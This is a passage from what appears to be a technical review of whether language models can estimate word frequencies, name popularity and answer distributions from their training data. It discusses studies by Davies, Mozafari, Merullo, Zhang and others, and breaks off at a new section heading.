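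Davies repeated this for four patterns with each corpus, and GPT-4o ranked a phrase from the corpus first in seven of the eight lists. He concludes that the models use different processes for generating phrases and for judging them. Gemini's results fit this conclusion less well, because Gemini ranked one of its own phrases first in seven of the eight lists.

The models also did badly when Davies asked for the most common words that fit a spelling pattern. Between a third and a half of their suggestions were in neither corpus's top 20. Gemini's list of words starting with "spri" began with "spirit", "spirited", "spiritual" and "spiritually", none of which start with those letters. Because models work with tokens and not letters, they can fail a spelling task even if they have learned which words are common.

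Davies calls this work a "first attempt". The tests are small, and published frequency lists, possibly including COCA's own, may be in the models' training data. Memorised lists would probably help most with the 150 most common words. In *Why not just use AI instead of corpora?*, Davies (2026) repeats that models are better at analysing language data than at generating it, but he relies on the same tests from 2025, and both models have since been replaced. Testing newer models would require new words, because his tables are now online and he expects later models to learn from them.

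### Rating how familiar a word is

Psychologists have much more data on a related question, how familiar words are to people. They often need this information, for example to choose equally well-known words for a reading experiment, and usually get it by asking people to rate words on a scale. In *Moving beyond word frequency based on tally counting*, Brysbaert, Martinez and Reviriego Vasallo (2024) had GPT-4o produce familiarity ratings for more than 400,000 English words and phrases.

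In *AI-generated estimates of familiarity, concreteness, valence and arousal*, Martínez, Conde and colleagues (2024) used a Spanish translation of the same prompt. The prompt defines a very familiar word as one you see or hear often and recognise easily, then tells the model to rate a word from 1 to 7. They repeated the whole prompt for each word and looked up the probabilities of the five most likely answers. In their example, the Spanish word "cantina" (canteen) has a probability of 0.52 for a rating of 4, 0.44 for a 3, and 0.04 in total for 5, 6 and 2. Weighting each rating by its probability gives an average of about 3.6. This average includes information missing from the model's written answer, which would be 4, but using averages performed only slightly better than using written answers.

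The model's ratings are close to people's. Martínez and colleagues report that the English ratings correlated at 0.80 with human ratings of 4,515 words and at 0.67 with how often words occur in film and television subtitles. In *Crowdsourced and AI-generated age-of-acquisition (AoA) norms for vocabulary in print*, Green, Kong and colleagues (2025) report correlations of 0.66 to 0.86 with different sets of human ratings, which is about how well the human sets agree with each other. When people have to decide quickly whether a string of letters is a word, the model's ratings predict their performance better than the best word counts do.

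Some of the human ratings have been public for decades, so GPT-4o may have memorised them. Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Updating the German Psycholinguistic Word Toolbox with AI-Generated Estimates*, avoided this problem by collecting new ratings of about 11,000 German words. The new ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with the answers of GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released in 2024. Fine-tuning the model on 6,000 of the new ratings raised the correlation for the remaining words to 0.91.

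More powerful models don't necessarily do better at this. In *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025) got worse results from GPT-4.5 than from the older GPT-4o.

Familiarity and frequency can differ considerably, although *Word Familiarity and Frequency* (2018) notes that researchers have often treated familiarity ratings as a measure of exposure. The two differ especially for rare words built from common parts. Germans rarely see the word "Fußballfanatiker" (football fanatic), but they easily recognise it. People in the German study gave such words high ratings, and so did GPT-4o-mini. Corpus frequency, which had a correlation of 0.68 with the new human ratings, therefore predicted them less well than the model did.

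Across about 3,000 words, GPT-4o-mini's familiarity ratings correlated at 0.72 with corpus counts. When an earlier study asked German students how often words are used, their answers correlated at 0.68 with the same counts, but at only 0.55 with the model's ratings. So the ratings contain information about frequency, but they aren't frequency estimates.

The researchers chose to ask about familiarity partly because the usual question about frequency, "How often have you encountered the word?", is awkward to put to a model. Martínez and colleagues point out that it would have to be reworded to ask how often an average person encounters the word. The German prompt tells the model to answer as a native speaker of German. The ratings are therefore predictions about people, which is what psychologists want, and none of these prompts asks what was in the model's training text.

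A model's word probabilities may not show the same pattern as its ratings. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) measured the probabilities that GPT-J, an older open model, gave to English words in neutral contexts. People find a rare word like "precancellation" familiar because they know its parts, but GPT-J's probabilities didn't show this effect. The comparison with GPT-4o-mini is loose, since the models and languages differ, but it suggests that a familiarity rating can depend on more than the probability the model gives the word.

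The German ratings also contain some very large errors. "Hakenkreuz" (swastika) got an average of 6.4 out of 7 from people and 1.0 from GPT-4o-mini. "Wütig", an unusual variant of the German word for "furious", got 2.9 from people and 6.0 from the model. "Hakenkreuz" is roughly 50 times as common as "Wütig" in the corpora that Conde and colleagues used. Nearly all the words that the model underrated most were taboo words, so the ratings are least reliable for the words an auditor would ask about to find out how much hateful text a model was trained on. Post-training that discourages offensive language might explain the low ratings for taboo words, but not the 1.1 that the model gave "Ecktisch" (corner table).

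## Judging how well known a name is, checked against exact counts

Davies's word tests used corpora other than the models' own training text. Mozafari and colleagues avoided this problem by testing two open models, OLMo-3-7B and OLMo-3.1-32B. They asked the models how popular various people, places and things are, and compared the answers with how often each name occurs in both models' training text.

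### Counting the names

Mozafari and colleagues drew names from Wikidata, a public database of facts, taking 5,000 random entries for each of five types: people, locations, organisations, works of art and products. Many entries list aliases, and some would inflate a count, such as "us" for the United States. The researchers therefore used GPT-4.1 to remove aliases that could refer to anything else. They then used Infini-gram to count each name and its remaining aliases in 7.4 trillion tokens, covering every stage of training before post-training.

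This total is higher than Ettinger and colleagues' figure, perhaps because the search tool splits text into tokens differently, but the difference should hardly affect the order of the names. The corpus also departs from the ordinary web, because Ettinger and colleagues gave extra weight to pages on science and software and repeated the best pages on each topic up to seven times. A programming tool may therefore occur much more often in this corpus than its fame would suggest.

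For each type, Mozafari and colleagues kept the 200 names with the highest counts and the 200 with the lowest, 2,000 names in all. They dropped the 4,600 names of each type in between because comparing all 5,000 with each other would have taken about 750 million prompts.

The two groups probably differ greatly in how often their names occur. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) counted names from another selection of Wikidata in an earlier Olmo corpus. About two thirds of the names occurred fewer than 1,000 times, and about 5 per cent occurred more than 100,000 times. If the new corpus is similar, most names in the top group occur over a hundred times as often as those in the bottom group.

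### Scores, comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

The researchers asked the model about popularity in two ways. First, they told it to act as a popularity estimator "based on your data and general knowledge" and score a name from 0 to 1000 in whole numbers. They ran this prompt three times per name and averaged the scores. Second, they gave it two names of the same type and asked it to say which was more popular and briefly explain why. They ran this prompt three times per pair and took the majority answer.

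Pairwise answers do not directly give a ranking, and they can contradict each other. For example, a language model may put Lyon above Dijon, Dijon above Nice and Nice above Lyon. Mozafari and colleagues therefore used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rate competitors from records of who beat whom. It gives each name a positive number called its strength. Under this method, a name with strength s beats a name with strength t with probability s/(s + t). The method chooses the strengths that make the actual results most probable, and at those strengths each name's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

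Suppose each pair of cities among Paris, Lyon and Dijon is compared 15 times, and Paris wins 22 comparisons in total, Lyon 15 and Dijon 8. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit these totals exactly. Paris should win 4/6 of its 15 comparisons with Lyon, which is 10, and 4/5 of its 15 with Dijon, which is 12, for a total of 22. Lyon should win 5 against Paris and 10 against Dijon, and Dijon should win 3 against Paris and 5 against Lyon. Only the ratios matter, so 8, 4 and 2 would fit equally well.

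When every name is compared with every other name equally often, ranking the names by strength gives the same order as ranking them by number of wins. Mozafari and colleagues compared all the pairs and used only the order, so counting wins would have given them the same results.

### How closely the answers followed the counts

The table shows rank correlations with exposure, averaged over the five types. The last row uses visits to each name's Wikipedia page from July 2015 to the end of 2024, which don't depend on the model.

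| Ranking | All names | 200 most frequent | 200 least frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B model, comparisons | 0.795 | 0.509 | 0.308 |
| 32B model, scores | 0.753 | 0.358 | 0.243 |
| 7B model, comparisons | 0.737 | 0.450 | 0.283 |
| 7B model, scores | 0.614 | 0.302 | 0.235 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.408 | 0.101 |

The larger model's comparisons matched exposure better than page views did in every column, but the agreement within each group is modest. A rank correlation of 0.509 roughly means that two names picked at random would be in the right order about 68 per cent of the time, and 0.308 means about 60 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

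Results for the rarest names also varied a lot by type. The 32B model's comparisons scored 0.481 for obscure products but only 0.137 for obscure people, which is barely better than chance. Page views were no help for obscure people, scoring 0.003.

### Why the overall figure is so high

Leaving out the middle of the range inflates the overall correlations. A judge who could tell only whether a name belongs to the famous group or the obscure one, and ordered the names randomly within each group, would already get a correlation of 0.75. The ranks within one group spread over half the full range, so their variance is a quarter of the total. The other three quarters comes from the gap between the groups, which the judge gets exactly right.

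Page views (0.755) and the 32B model's scores (0.753) therefore did about as well overall as correctly sorting the names into two groups without ordering them further. They also got some of the order within the groups right, so they must have put some names in the wrong group. The same is true of the 32B model's comparisons, which would have reached about 0.85 if they had put every name in the right group and ordered names within the groups as well as they did.

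The figures for the separate groups are probably too low because each group covers a narrow range of counts. The result for an ordinary sample of names is probably in between, but we can't tell where from a study that leaves out names with mid-range counts.

### Popularity and exposure

Neither prompt asked about the training text. The scoring prompt mentioned "your data", but the comparison prompt, which produced better agreement with exposure, mentioned only general world knowledge. A model that ranked the names by fame, regardless of its exposure to them, would have been following that prompt. The study therefore can't show how well these models would answer if asked how often they had seen a name.

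Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgements "align more closely with exposure than with Wikipedia". Their main table doesn't establish this. It gives the correlation of the judgements with exposure (0.795 for the 32B model's comparisons) and of page views with exposure (0.755), but not of the judgements with page views. Given the first two figures, the missing one could be anything from 0.20 to nearly 1. If it is above 0.795, the 32B model's comparisons align more closely with Wikipedia than with exposure.

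With the missing figure one could also calculate a partial correlation, which measures how far two rankings agree beyond what they both share with a third. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, used partial rank correlations to separate three overlapping measures of popularity. For judgements J and page views V, with exposure E held constant, the formula is:

(r<sub>JV</sub> − r<sub>JE</sub> × r<sub>VE</sub>) / √((1 − r<sub>JE</sub>²)(1 − r<sub>VE</sub>²))

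If the judgements correlated with page views at 0.60, the result would be zero, which would mean that judgements and page views agree only because both follow exposure. If they correlated at 0.80, the result would be 0.50, and the judgements would contain a good deal of information about fame that the counts don't. Mozafari and colleagues have released their processed data, so anyone could calculate the actual result.

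Holding page views constant instead tests whether the judgements contain information about exposure that page views lack. The published figures show that the 32B model's comparisons do. They correlate with exposure more strongly than page views do, so the partial correlation is at least 0.38 whatever the value of the missing figure. When each type of name is analysed separately, this minimum ranges from 0.29 for people to 0.43 for works of art. The 7B model's averages are not enough to show the same for its judgements.

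This is good evidence that the larger model's judgements contain information about exposure that page views don't, but that information might still come from general knowledge. Page views are a crude measure of fame. A model that has learned which towns are capitals and which singers sold millions of records could estimate fame better than page views do, and its estimates would then also correlate better with exposure.

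Shared names could have the same effect. Suppose the random draw from Wikidata picked a little-known footballer who shares a name with a film star. A search for that name would find all the film star's mentions, and a model given only the name would probably judge it famous, but the page views would be the footballer's. Exposure and the model's judgement would then agree, and Wikipedia page views would look unreliable. GPT-4.1 screened the aliases for ambiguity, but an ambiguous main name could still cause this problem.

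A cleaner test would check whether the model ranks products from the heavily weighted science and software pages above equally famous names from other topics.

### Are comparisons a better way to ask?

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that comparisons reveal a model's sense of popularity more faithfully than scores do. Comparisons did better in every average, but they also used far more answers. The study's total of about 4.8 million prompts is consistent with asking about every pair in both orders, three times each, for both models. If so, each name's rank rests on about 2,400 answers, while its score rests on three. Averaging removes a lot of noise, so some of the advantage may come from the number of answers rather than the form of the question. A fairer test would average a few hundred scores per name, perhaps with the question worded differently each time.

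Other research suggests that asking a model to compare two items is sometimes less accurate than asking for a number for each. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and separately asked for each river's length. Ranking the rivers by the model's own numbers gave the right answer more often than asking it to compare them. The comparisons depended heavily on which name came first. The smallest Qwen3 model was nearly twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it chose more often. The items' fame also affected the answers, but less than their order did.

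The difference may arise because many pages state the length of the Danube, so a model can recall a number, but hardly any rate its popularity out of 1000. Asking about each pair in both orders would also have cancelled much of the order effect in the popularity study.

A model's own popularity scores can still be useful. Ni and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict whether a model's answers to factual questions were right. The network was correct 77.1 per cent of the time when it used only the probability the model gave its answer, and 83.7 per cent when it also used popularity measures from Wikidata and Wikipedia. With the model's own popularity estimates in place of those measures, it was correct 79.0 per cent of the time, less than a third of the improvement, so real counts are better where they are available.

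### When frequency itself drives an answer

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that how often a model has seen two names can affect which one it chooses. The researchers trained small models from scratch and repeatedly asked them questions such as which of two countries is larger. They then checked what best predicted the answers at each point in training: how often the model had seen each name so far, the order of the names in the question, or the true sizes.

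Frequency was the best predictor at first, but its predictive power peaked after about 200 training steps and faded by step 1,000. In some runs, the researchers chose the training text so that all countries appeared about equally often, and this early effect became much weaker. It nearly disappeared when they also balanced the practice questions they had mixed into the text. This is partly guaranteed by the design, because no name is much more frequent than another when the counts are about equal. Choosing different text also changes its subject matter. Even so, this is one of the few studies in this area to change the counts and measure how the answers changed.

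Chan and colleagues found the same early phase in OLMo-2 32B, a predecessor of the models in the popularity study. They tested it on 18 kinds of comparison. At the earliest saved version, frequency was the best predictor of the model's answers for 15 of them, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller of two values. When asked which country was smaller, the model still tended to choose the one it had seen more often. It was favoring names it had seen often, not using frequency as evidence about size.

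In an advanced model, the same tendency would improve answers about popularity even if the model had no sense of how often the name occurred. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) measured the probabilities that 22 models assigned to various names with no question attached, and found an average rank correlation of 0.70 with Wikipedia page views. Anyone with access to a model's probabilities can make this measurement. A useful check on the popularity study would be to rank its 2,000 names this way and see whether the models' stated judgements followed exposure any better than that ranking does.

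### Estimating exposure from inside a model

A model might also hold information about exposure that it doesn't use in its answers. Merullo and colleagues estimate counts from a model's internal workings, with a method that relies on facts linking a subject to an object, such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet".

Inside a language model, each token corresponds to a long list of numbers that many layers update in turn. For the text "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the list for the name at a middle layer, and o the final list from which the model gets its next word, "trumpet". The steps from s to o are complicated. A linear relational embedding replaces them with one simple formula:

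o ≈ Ws + b

W is a table of numbers and b is a list of numbers. Both are the same for every musician, so the formula represents the relation "plays the instrument" rather than any single fact. To find W, the researchers calculate how much each number in o would change if each number in s changed slightly, and average the results over eight examples. To find b, they subtract W times s from o in each example and average the differences. They then scale W up, because this procedure makes its effect too weak.

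Merullo and colleagues tested each formula in two main ways. They measured faithfulness, which is how often the formula and the full model produce the same next word. They also tested causality by running the formula backwards to work out how to change the numbers for Miles Davis so that the answer would become "guitar". They then made that change inside the model and checked whether it answered "guitar".

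In a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, average causality was above 0.9 once the pairs in a relation occurred together about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model. It made no difference whether the model reached the threshold early or late in training.

However, models can state facts correctly without such a formula. The 7B model placed stars in the right constellation 84 per cent of the time, although stars and constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average. Causality for this relation was just 44 per cent.

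To estimate exposure, Merullo and colleagues used these quality measures to train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The success rate of about 70 per cent mentioned earlier was for the objects of facts, such as "The Beatles", in relations the forest had not seen in training. A version that used only the language model's accuracy and the log probability it gave to the right answer scored about 30 percentage points lower. The full version's estimates were typically off by a factor of about 8, compared with about 67 for the simpler version.

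The program could also estimate counts for a model it was not trained on, but it had to be given the total size of that model's corpus. The table shows how often its estimates for objects were within a factor of ten.

| Trained on → tested on | With the formula's quality | With log probabilities and accuracy | Always guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo → GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| GPT-J → Olmo | 49% | 41% | 41% |

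The improvement is clear in one direction but small in the other, especially since the results varied by about 12 points between runs. Some of the program's errors were huge, such as its estimate that the constellation Boötes occurred 974,550 times in GPT-J's corpus, when the true count was 2,817. Its estimates of how often a subject and object occurred together were also little better than guessing the average, even though the formulas depend on that frequency.

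These results show that a model's internal workings contain a rough record of exposure that is hard to see in its output probabilities. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that their study is correlational, since they lacked the resources to retrain the models with different counts. One could test whether a model uses this record when it answers by checking whether its popularity judgements for the same names follow the program's estimates, even where the program makes errors.

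### Word frequency in the output layer

Researchers have found more specific places where a model stores the frequency of single tokens. In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) studied OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. GPT-2 adds the same list of numbers, called a bias, just before it produces its next-word probabilities, whatever the text. This makes common words more probable and rare words less so. In the smallest GPT-2, how strongly the bias favoured each word had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the word's frequency in the training text.

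Removing the bias from that model moved its average predictions much further from the corpus frequencies, raising the KL divergence from 0.14 to 0.83. In the largest GPT-2, the divergence rose only to 0.17, so larger models must handle frequency mostly in other ways. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) identifies one of them. Certain units in a model's last layer push its predictions towards or away from overall word frequencies, which models fall back on when they are unsure what comes next.

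The bias also changes when the data change. When Kobayashi and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on summaries of machine learning papers, the correlation between the bias and word frequencies in the summaries rose from 0.38 to 0.62, while the correlation with the original corpus fell from 0.78 to 0.73. So the bias does follow the counts, but the model uses it to predict words, and nobody has shown that a model can report what the bias contains. Names usually consist of several tokens, and Chan and colleagues leave open whether models have anything similar that tracks how often a whole name occurs.

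## Stating a whole distribution

Stating a distribution requires more of a model than ranking names does. The model also has to judge how much more often California appears than Wyoming, for example, and its percentages must add up to 100. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave two commercial models this task for the American states and compared their answers with counts from a large web corpus.

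### Naming a state five hundred times

The researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 the question "Name a US state" in three ways. When they asked for one state at a time, 500 times, the models kept repeating a few states, such as California and Texas. When they asked for a list of all possible answers, the models named every state once, which amounts to giving all 50 an equal share. Finally, they asked for all possible answers with a probability for each "relative to the full distribution", and averaged the probabilities over ten trials. A model's stated distribution is the set of answers and probabilities it writes out in this way.

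For comparison, they counted the names of the states in a version of RedPajama with about 900 million web documents. The table shows the KL divergence between these counts and the models' answers, where zero is a perfect match.

| How they asked | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| One state at a time | 14.89 | 16.16 |
| A list of states | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| States with probabilities | 0.132 | 0.122 |

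The top row mostly reflects how the researchers handled states that the models never named. The divergence for a missing state is infinite, so they must have given these states some tiny share. The other two rows are more informative. Giving every state an equal share already scores 0.438, and stating probabilities reduces that by about 70 per cent.

The remaining error is not small. For moderate errors, KL divergence is about half the average squared error in the logarithms of the shares, so a divergence of 0.12 corresponds to stated shares that are typically too high or too low by a factor of about 1.6. A state with 3 per cent of the mentions would typically get about 2 or 5 per cent. These figures come from averaging ten distributions, which cancels some of their errors, so a single answer would do worse on average.

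### Why an assistant repeats itself

Zhang and colleagues trace the repetition to the people who rate answers during post-training. In one common method, raters compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward formula to their choices. Training then adjusts the model to earn a high reward without moving too far from the base model, which is the model as it was after pretraining. If raters like text that sounds familiar, the reward for an answer y to a question x will partly depend on how probable the base model finds that answer:

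r(x, y) = r<sub>true</sub>(x, y) + α ln p<sub>base</sub>(y | x)

Here r<sub>true</sub> is the answer's real quality and α is the weight that raters give to typical text. Training looks for the model p with the highest average reward, minus a penalty of β times its KL divergence from the base model. This problem has a known solution:

p(y | x) ∝ p<sub>base</sub>(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", since the probabilities still have to be scaled to add up to 1. Putting the first formula into the second turns α ln p<sub>base</sub> into an extra power of p<sub>base</sub>:

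p(y | x) ∝ p<sub>base</sub>(y | x)<sup>1 + α/β</sup> × exp(r<sub>true</sub>(x, y)/β)

All 50 states are equally good answers to "Name a US state", so the last factor is the same for each and cancels. The trained model's distribution is then proportional to the base distribution raised to the power 1 + α/β.

To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and the same correctness rating, and checked whether people rated the more typical answer as more helpful. With Llama 3.1 405B as the base model, they estimated α at 0.57. If β is 0.1, a value chosen here only for illustration, the power is 6.7. If the base model names California twice as often as Ohio, the assistant would then name it about 100 times as often (2<sup>6.7</sup> ≈ 104). Even a ratio of 5 to 4 would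 grow to more than 4 to 1. The states would stay in the same order, but their shares would be badly distorted.

The figure of 100 to 1 assumes that the answer is one token long. The researchers fitted α to the average log probability per token, while the derivation uses the total for the whole answer, and the two are the same for a one-token answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average is a weight of 0.0057 on the total. The power would then be 1.057, and a ratio of 2 to 1 would rise only to 2.08 to 1. The people who rated HelpSteer read full responses, so we can't tell from their ratings how strongly raters prefer typical one-word answers.

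Raters' preferences also can't be the whole cause. Zhang and colleagues scored the variety of a model's poems out of 100 at several stages of training. The base model scored 45.4. After training on example conversations, which involves no comparisons between answers, the score under ordinary prompting had already fallen to 20.8. Training on preferences then lowered it to 10.8.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* found a similar pattern by asking models to draw from distributions given in the prompt. It measured the error as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For OLMo-2, the average distance rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after training on examples, 0.411 after training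 on preferences and 0.442 after training with rewards for correct answers. It also rose from 0.20 to 0.45 for a Mistral model whose developers describe no training on human preferences. Further pretraining on code did not increase the error of a Qwen model.

### Does stating probabilities bring the base distribution back?

Zhang and colleagues argue that a model that gives only its most likely reply can still reveal a distribution if that reply contains one. Such a model names the same state each time it is asked for one, but when asked for states with probabilities, it gives a set of probabilities that someone can draw from to get varied answers again.

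The paper proves that these answers can match the base model's by setting the written probabilities equal to the base model's. This shows that the format can express the right probabilities, but gives no reason to expect the model to write them. The paper acknowledges that the result depends on how accurately the model writes the probabilities, and that any errors carry over to the answers drawn from them.

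The experiment with the states doesn't test this theory directly. The theory is about how the base model would answer "Name a US state", while the RedPajama counts include every mention of a state. Web pages mention Ohio in weather reports, court rulings and football results, but hardly ever in reply to that question. The base models behind Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 are not public, so outsiders can't compare the stated probabilities with the base models' probabilities.

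In the test with poems, the researchers did have the base model. After training on preferences, the model kept about two thirds of the base model's variety when asked for several poems with probabilities, and less than a quarter when asked for one poem at a time. But this measures how much the poems differ from each other, not whether the probabilities written next to them were right.

A larger test used 40 questions, each with at least 20 correct answers. The researchers collected 100 answers per question from each of eight models and compared how often each answer came up with its frequency in RedPajama. Unlike the main result for the states, this test ignored the stated probabilities and scored only the answers. The average divergence was 14.43 when the models gave one answer at a time, 4.27 when they listed 20 at a time, and 3.50 when they listed 20 with probabilities, so most of the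 improvement came from asking for a list. Listing also limits how uneven the results can be. If the 20 answers in each list are all different, no answer can appear more than five times among the 100, however common it is in the corpus.

### Corpus or census?

The low divergence for the states is the paper's best evidence that a model can report frequencies from its training data. Zhang and colleagues call the test a proof of concept. One of its two main weaknesses is that RedPajama is only a stand-in for the secret training data of Claude and GPT-4.1. This may not matter much, since large collections of English web pages probably mention the states in similar proportions.

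A more serious problem is that states with more people get more mentions, and both models have certainly learned the states' populations. The states' shares of the population in the 2020 census diverge from equal shares by about 0.45, and their shares of the RedPajama counts diverge by 0.438. Two distributions can be equally uneven without matching, but the similarity suggests that a model could have scored well by reporting each state's share of the population.

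The missing control is to score the census figures against the RedPajama counts in the same way as the models' answers. If the census figures scored 0.05, the models' 0.12 would be worse than the census figures alone. If they scored 0.30, the models' answers would reflect something about mentions that population doesn't capture, although the models might still have got it from general knowledge, such as which states have famous cities or close elections.

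One could also look at states whose names have other common uses, such as Washington and Georgia, because those names should appear more often than the states' populations suggest. Washington has about 2.3 per cent of the population of the 50 states, so a model relying on population should give it roughly that share. A model that reported how often it had seen the word should give it a much larger one.

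It would be even better to ask an open model about topics that its corpus over-represents, or to use a planted statistic, which a model can't guess from knowledge of the world. The wording of the question also matters, because "the full distribution" could mean the distribution of mentions, of people or of the model's own answers, and the prompt contained no question about training data.

### Stated and sampled opinions

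Much more research compares the distribution a model states with the distribution of its answers when it is sampled many times, because social scientists hope to use models in place of survey respondents. These studies take the right answers from real surveys, so they test what models know about people, not what was in their training text.

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) asked models how groups such as Democrats or women would answer multiple-choice questions. Two of the three sets of questions came from existing surveys. For the third, 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books. The models answered in three ways: by stating the percentages, by writing 30 simulated answers in a row, and through the probabilities they gave to each option as the next word. The table shows the total variation distance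 from people's real answers, so lower is better.

| Model | Stated percentages | 30 simulated answers | Next-word probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Giving every option an equal share would have produced an error of 0.363. All the stated percentages had smaller errors than that, and all the next-word probabilities had larger ones. The errors for simulated answers were 9 to 44 per cent larger than those for stated percentages. Part of this gap comes from using only 30 answers, since even a perfect simulator would have had an error of 0.115.

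These results don't show what the models could state from memory alone. Half of the prompts included the group's real percentages for five similar questions. The models also did worse on the book ratings than on questions about politics and values. The ratings were new, so the models couldn't have seen them in training, but tastes in books may also be harder to predict than political views.

Later studies found the same advantage for stated distributions. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* tested GPT-4o on 100 opinion questions. The distance between the model's stated percentages and the survey results was 0.22. When the researchers had the model answer as 100 different people and pooled the answers, the distance was 0.46. When they repeated some questions 50 times with the same imaginary person, all 50 answers were the same in 57 per cent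 of cases.

Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, compared five models on three surveys, where a score of 100 meant a perfect match with the real survey results. Without a description of the group, stated distributions averaged 80.1 and sampled ones 64.0, though the sampled ones were at a disadvantage because each was based on only five answers. After the researchers trained a simple statistical correction on some of the real results, the averages for the remaining questions rose to 85.1 for stated distributions and 84.6 for sampled ones.

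The advantage doesn't hold for every model. OLMo-2-7B, the smallest of the five, did better when sampled on two of the three surveys. On the science and health survey, it scored 67.7 when sampled and 59.8 when it stated its percentages. This makes it harder to use OLMo, whose training data is public, to check stated distributions against a corpus. A small model may simply be bad at writing out a sensible set of percentages.

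Training also affects how varied a model's answers are. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on tasks such as predicting how people play economic games and answer personality questionnaires, and pooled each model's predictions for individual people into a distribution. General-purpose models tended to underestimate how much people differ, even though they predicted the average more accurately. Models trained on behavioural data preserved more of this variation but were often worse at predicting what a particular person would do. Training on people's choices may have pushed the models' probabilities towards the frequencies of those choices, much as pretraining does with words.

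Accuracy also varies by country. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, asked models to state percentages for 144 questions from the World Values Survey and compared these percentages with answers from 66 countries and regions. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States but 0.786 for Egypt and 0.788 for Myanmar.

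A good score for a country doesn't necessarily mean that the training data had more text from there. The countries DeepSeek-R1 fitted well include Slovakia and Mongolia, which produce little of the text on the web. Some countries are easy to match because their answers are close to the world average. For most countries, that average matched the actual answers better than the model's stated distribution did.

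The language of the question also mattered. When Liu and colleagues asked in Chinese instead of English, without naming a country, the models' average score for China rose from 0.812 to 0.837. The models may report different distributions of opinions depending on how they are asked.

### Knowing the odds but failing to roll the dice

A model can fail to produce a distribution even when the prompt states it. Meister and colleagues told a model the exact bias of a coin and asked it to simulate a flip. Its next-word probabilities for heads and tails were far from that bias. It came much closer when it wrote 30 flips in a row or stated the probability of heads.

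In the study of instruction-tuned models, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78 per cent of calls when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52 per cent of calls. It also failed to follow probabilities given in the prompt. When asked to choose option 1 half the time and option 5 half the time, it chose option 1 every time. The distributions it stated in these tests were almost perfect, with an average distance of 0.03 from the correct ones. But this doesn't show that it could state a distribution learned in training, because it only had to repeat or illustrate numbers from the prompt.

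Changing the sampling settings doesn't solve the problem. The usual setting is temperature, which divides the differences between the log probabilities of possible next words, so a higher temperature gives unlikely words a better chance. For some of the distributions, the log probabilities of the top two options differed by 14 nats, so one option was more than a million times as likely as the other. A split of 70 and 30 per cent would require a difference of only ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. That would take a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI allows at most 2.

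Newer models have the same problem. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to guard four servers by choosing one to inspect each time, with equal probability. Over 1,024 separate calls, it inspected server C 70 per cent of the time and server B 30 per cent, and almost never checked the other two. An attacker who noticed this would succeed 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent if the model had chosen evenly.

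These models lack a source of randomness. When Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt, the larger models could turn it into a correct draw. With seven colours, for example, a model can divide the range into seven equal parts and name the colour for the part that contains the number.

Earlier answers can also help a model spread out its later ones. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) found that models sampled from simple distributions with modest success when they wrote many values in one reply, but kept giving the same few values when each came from a separate call. Gu and colleagues noticed that some of these long replies had about the right totals but repeated the same pattern every ten values, so the sequence was far from random.

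The base models were much closer to an even spread. When Gu and colleagues asked for a random digit, OLMo3-7B-Think gave one digit a probability of 69 per cent, while its base model gave each digit between 6 and 14 per cent.

Sampling an assistant's answers is therefore a poor way to check a distribution it states. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compared stated opinions with next-word probabilities and found that the two disagreed on the most popular answer for a large fraction of questions. A stated distribution can match a survey well and still describe the model's own answers badly. The model's narrow range of answers also doesn't prove that its stated distribution is wrong.

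Developers may soon remove this disagreement by training models to sample from the distributions they state, as *Sample What You Say* (2026) describes. This would make simulated surveys more consistent, but a model that stated the wrong percentages would learn to sample from them too.

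## Stating the bias of a coin seen only in training

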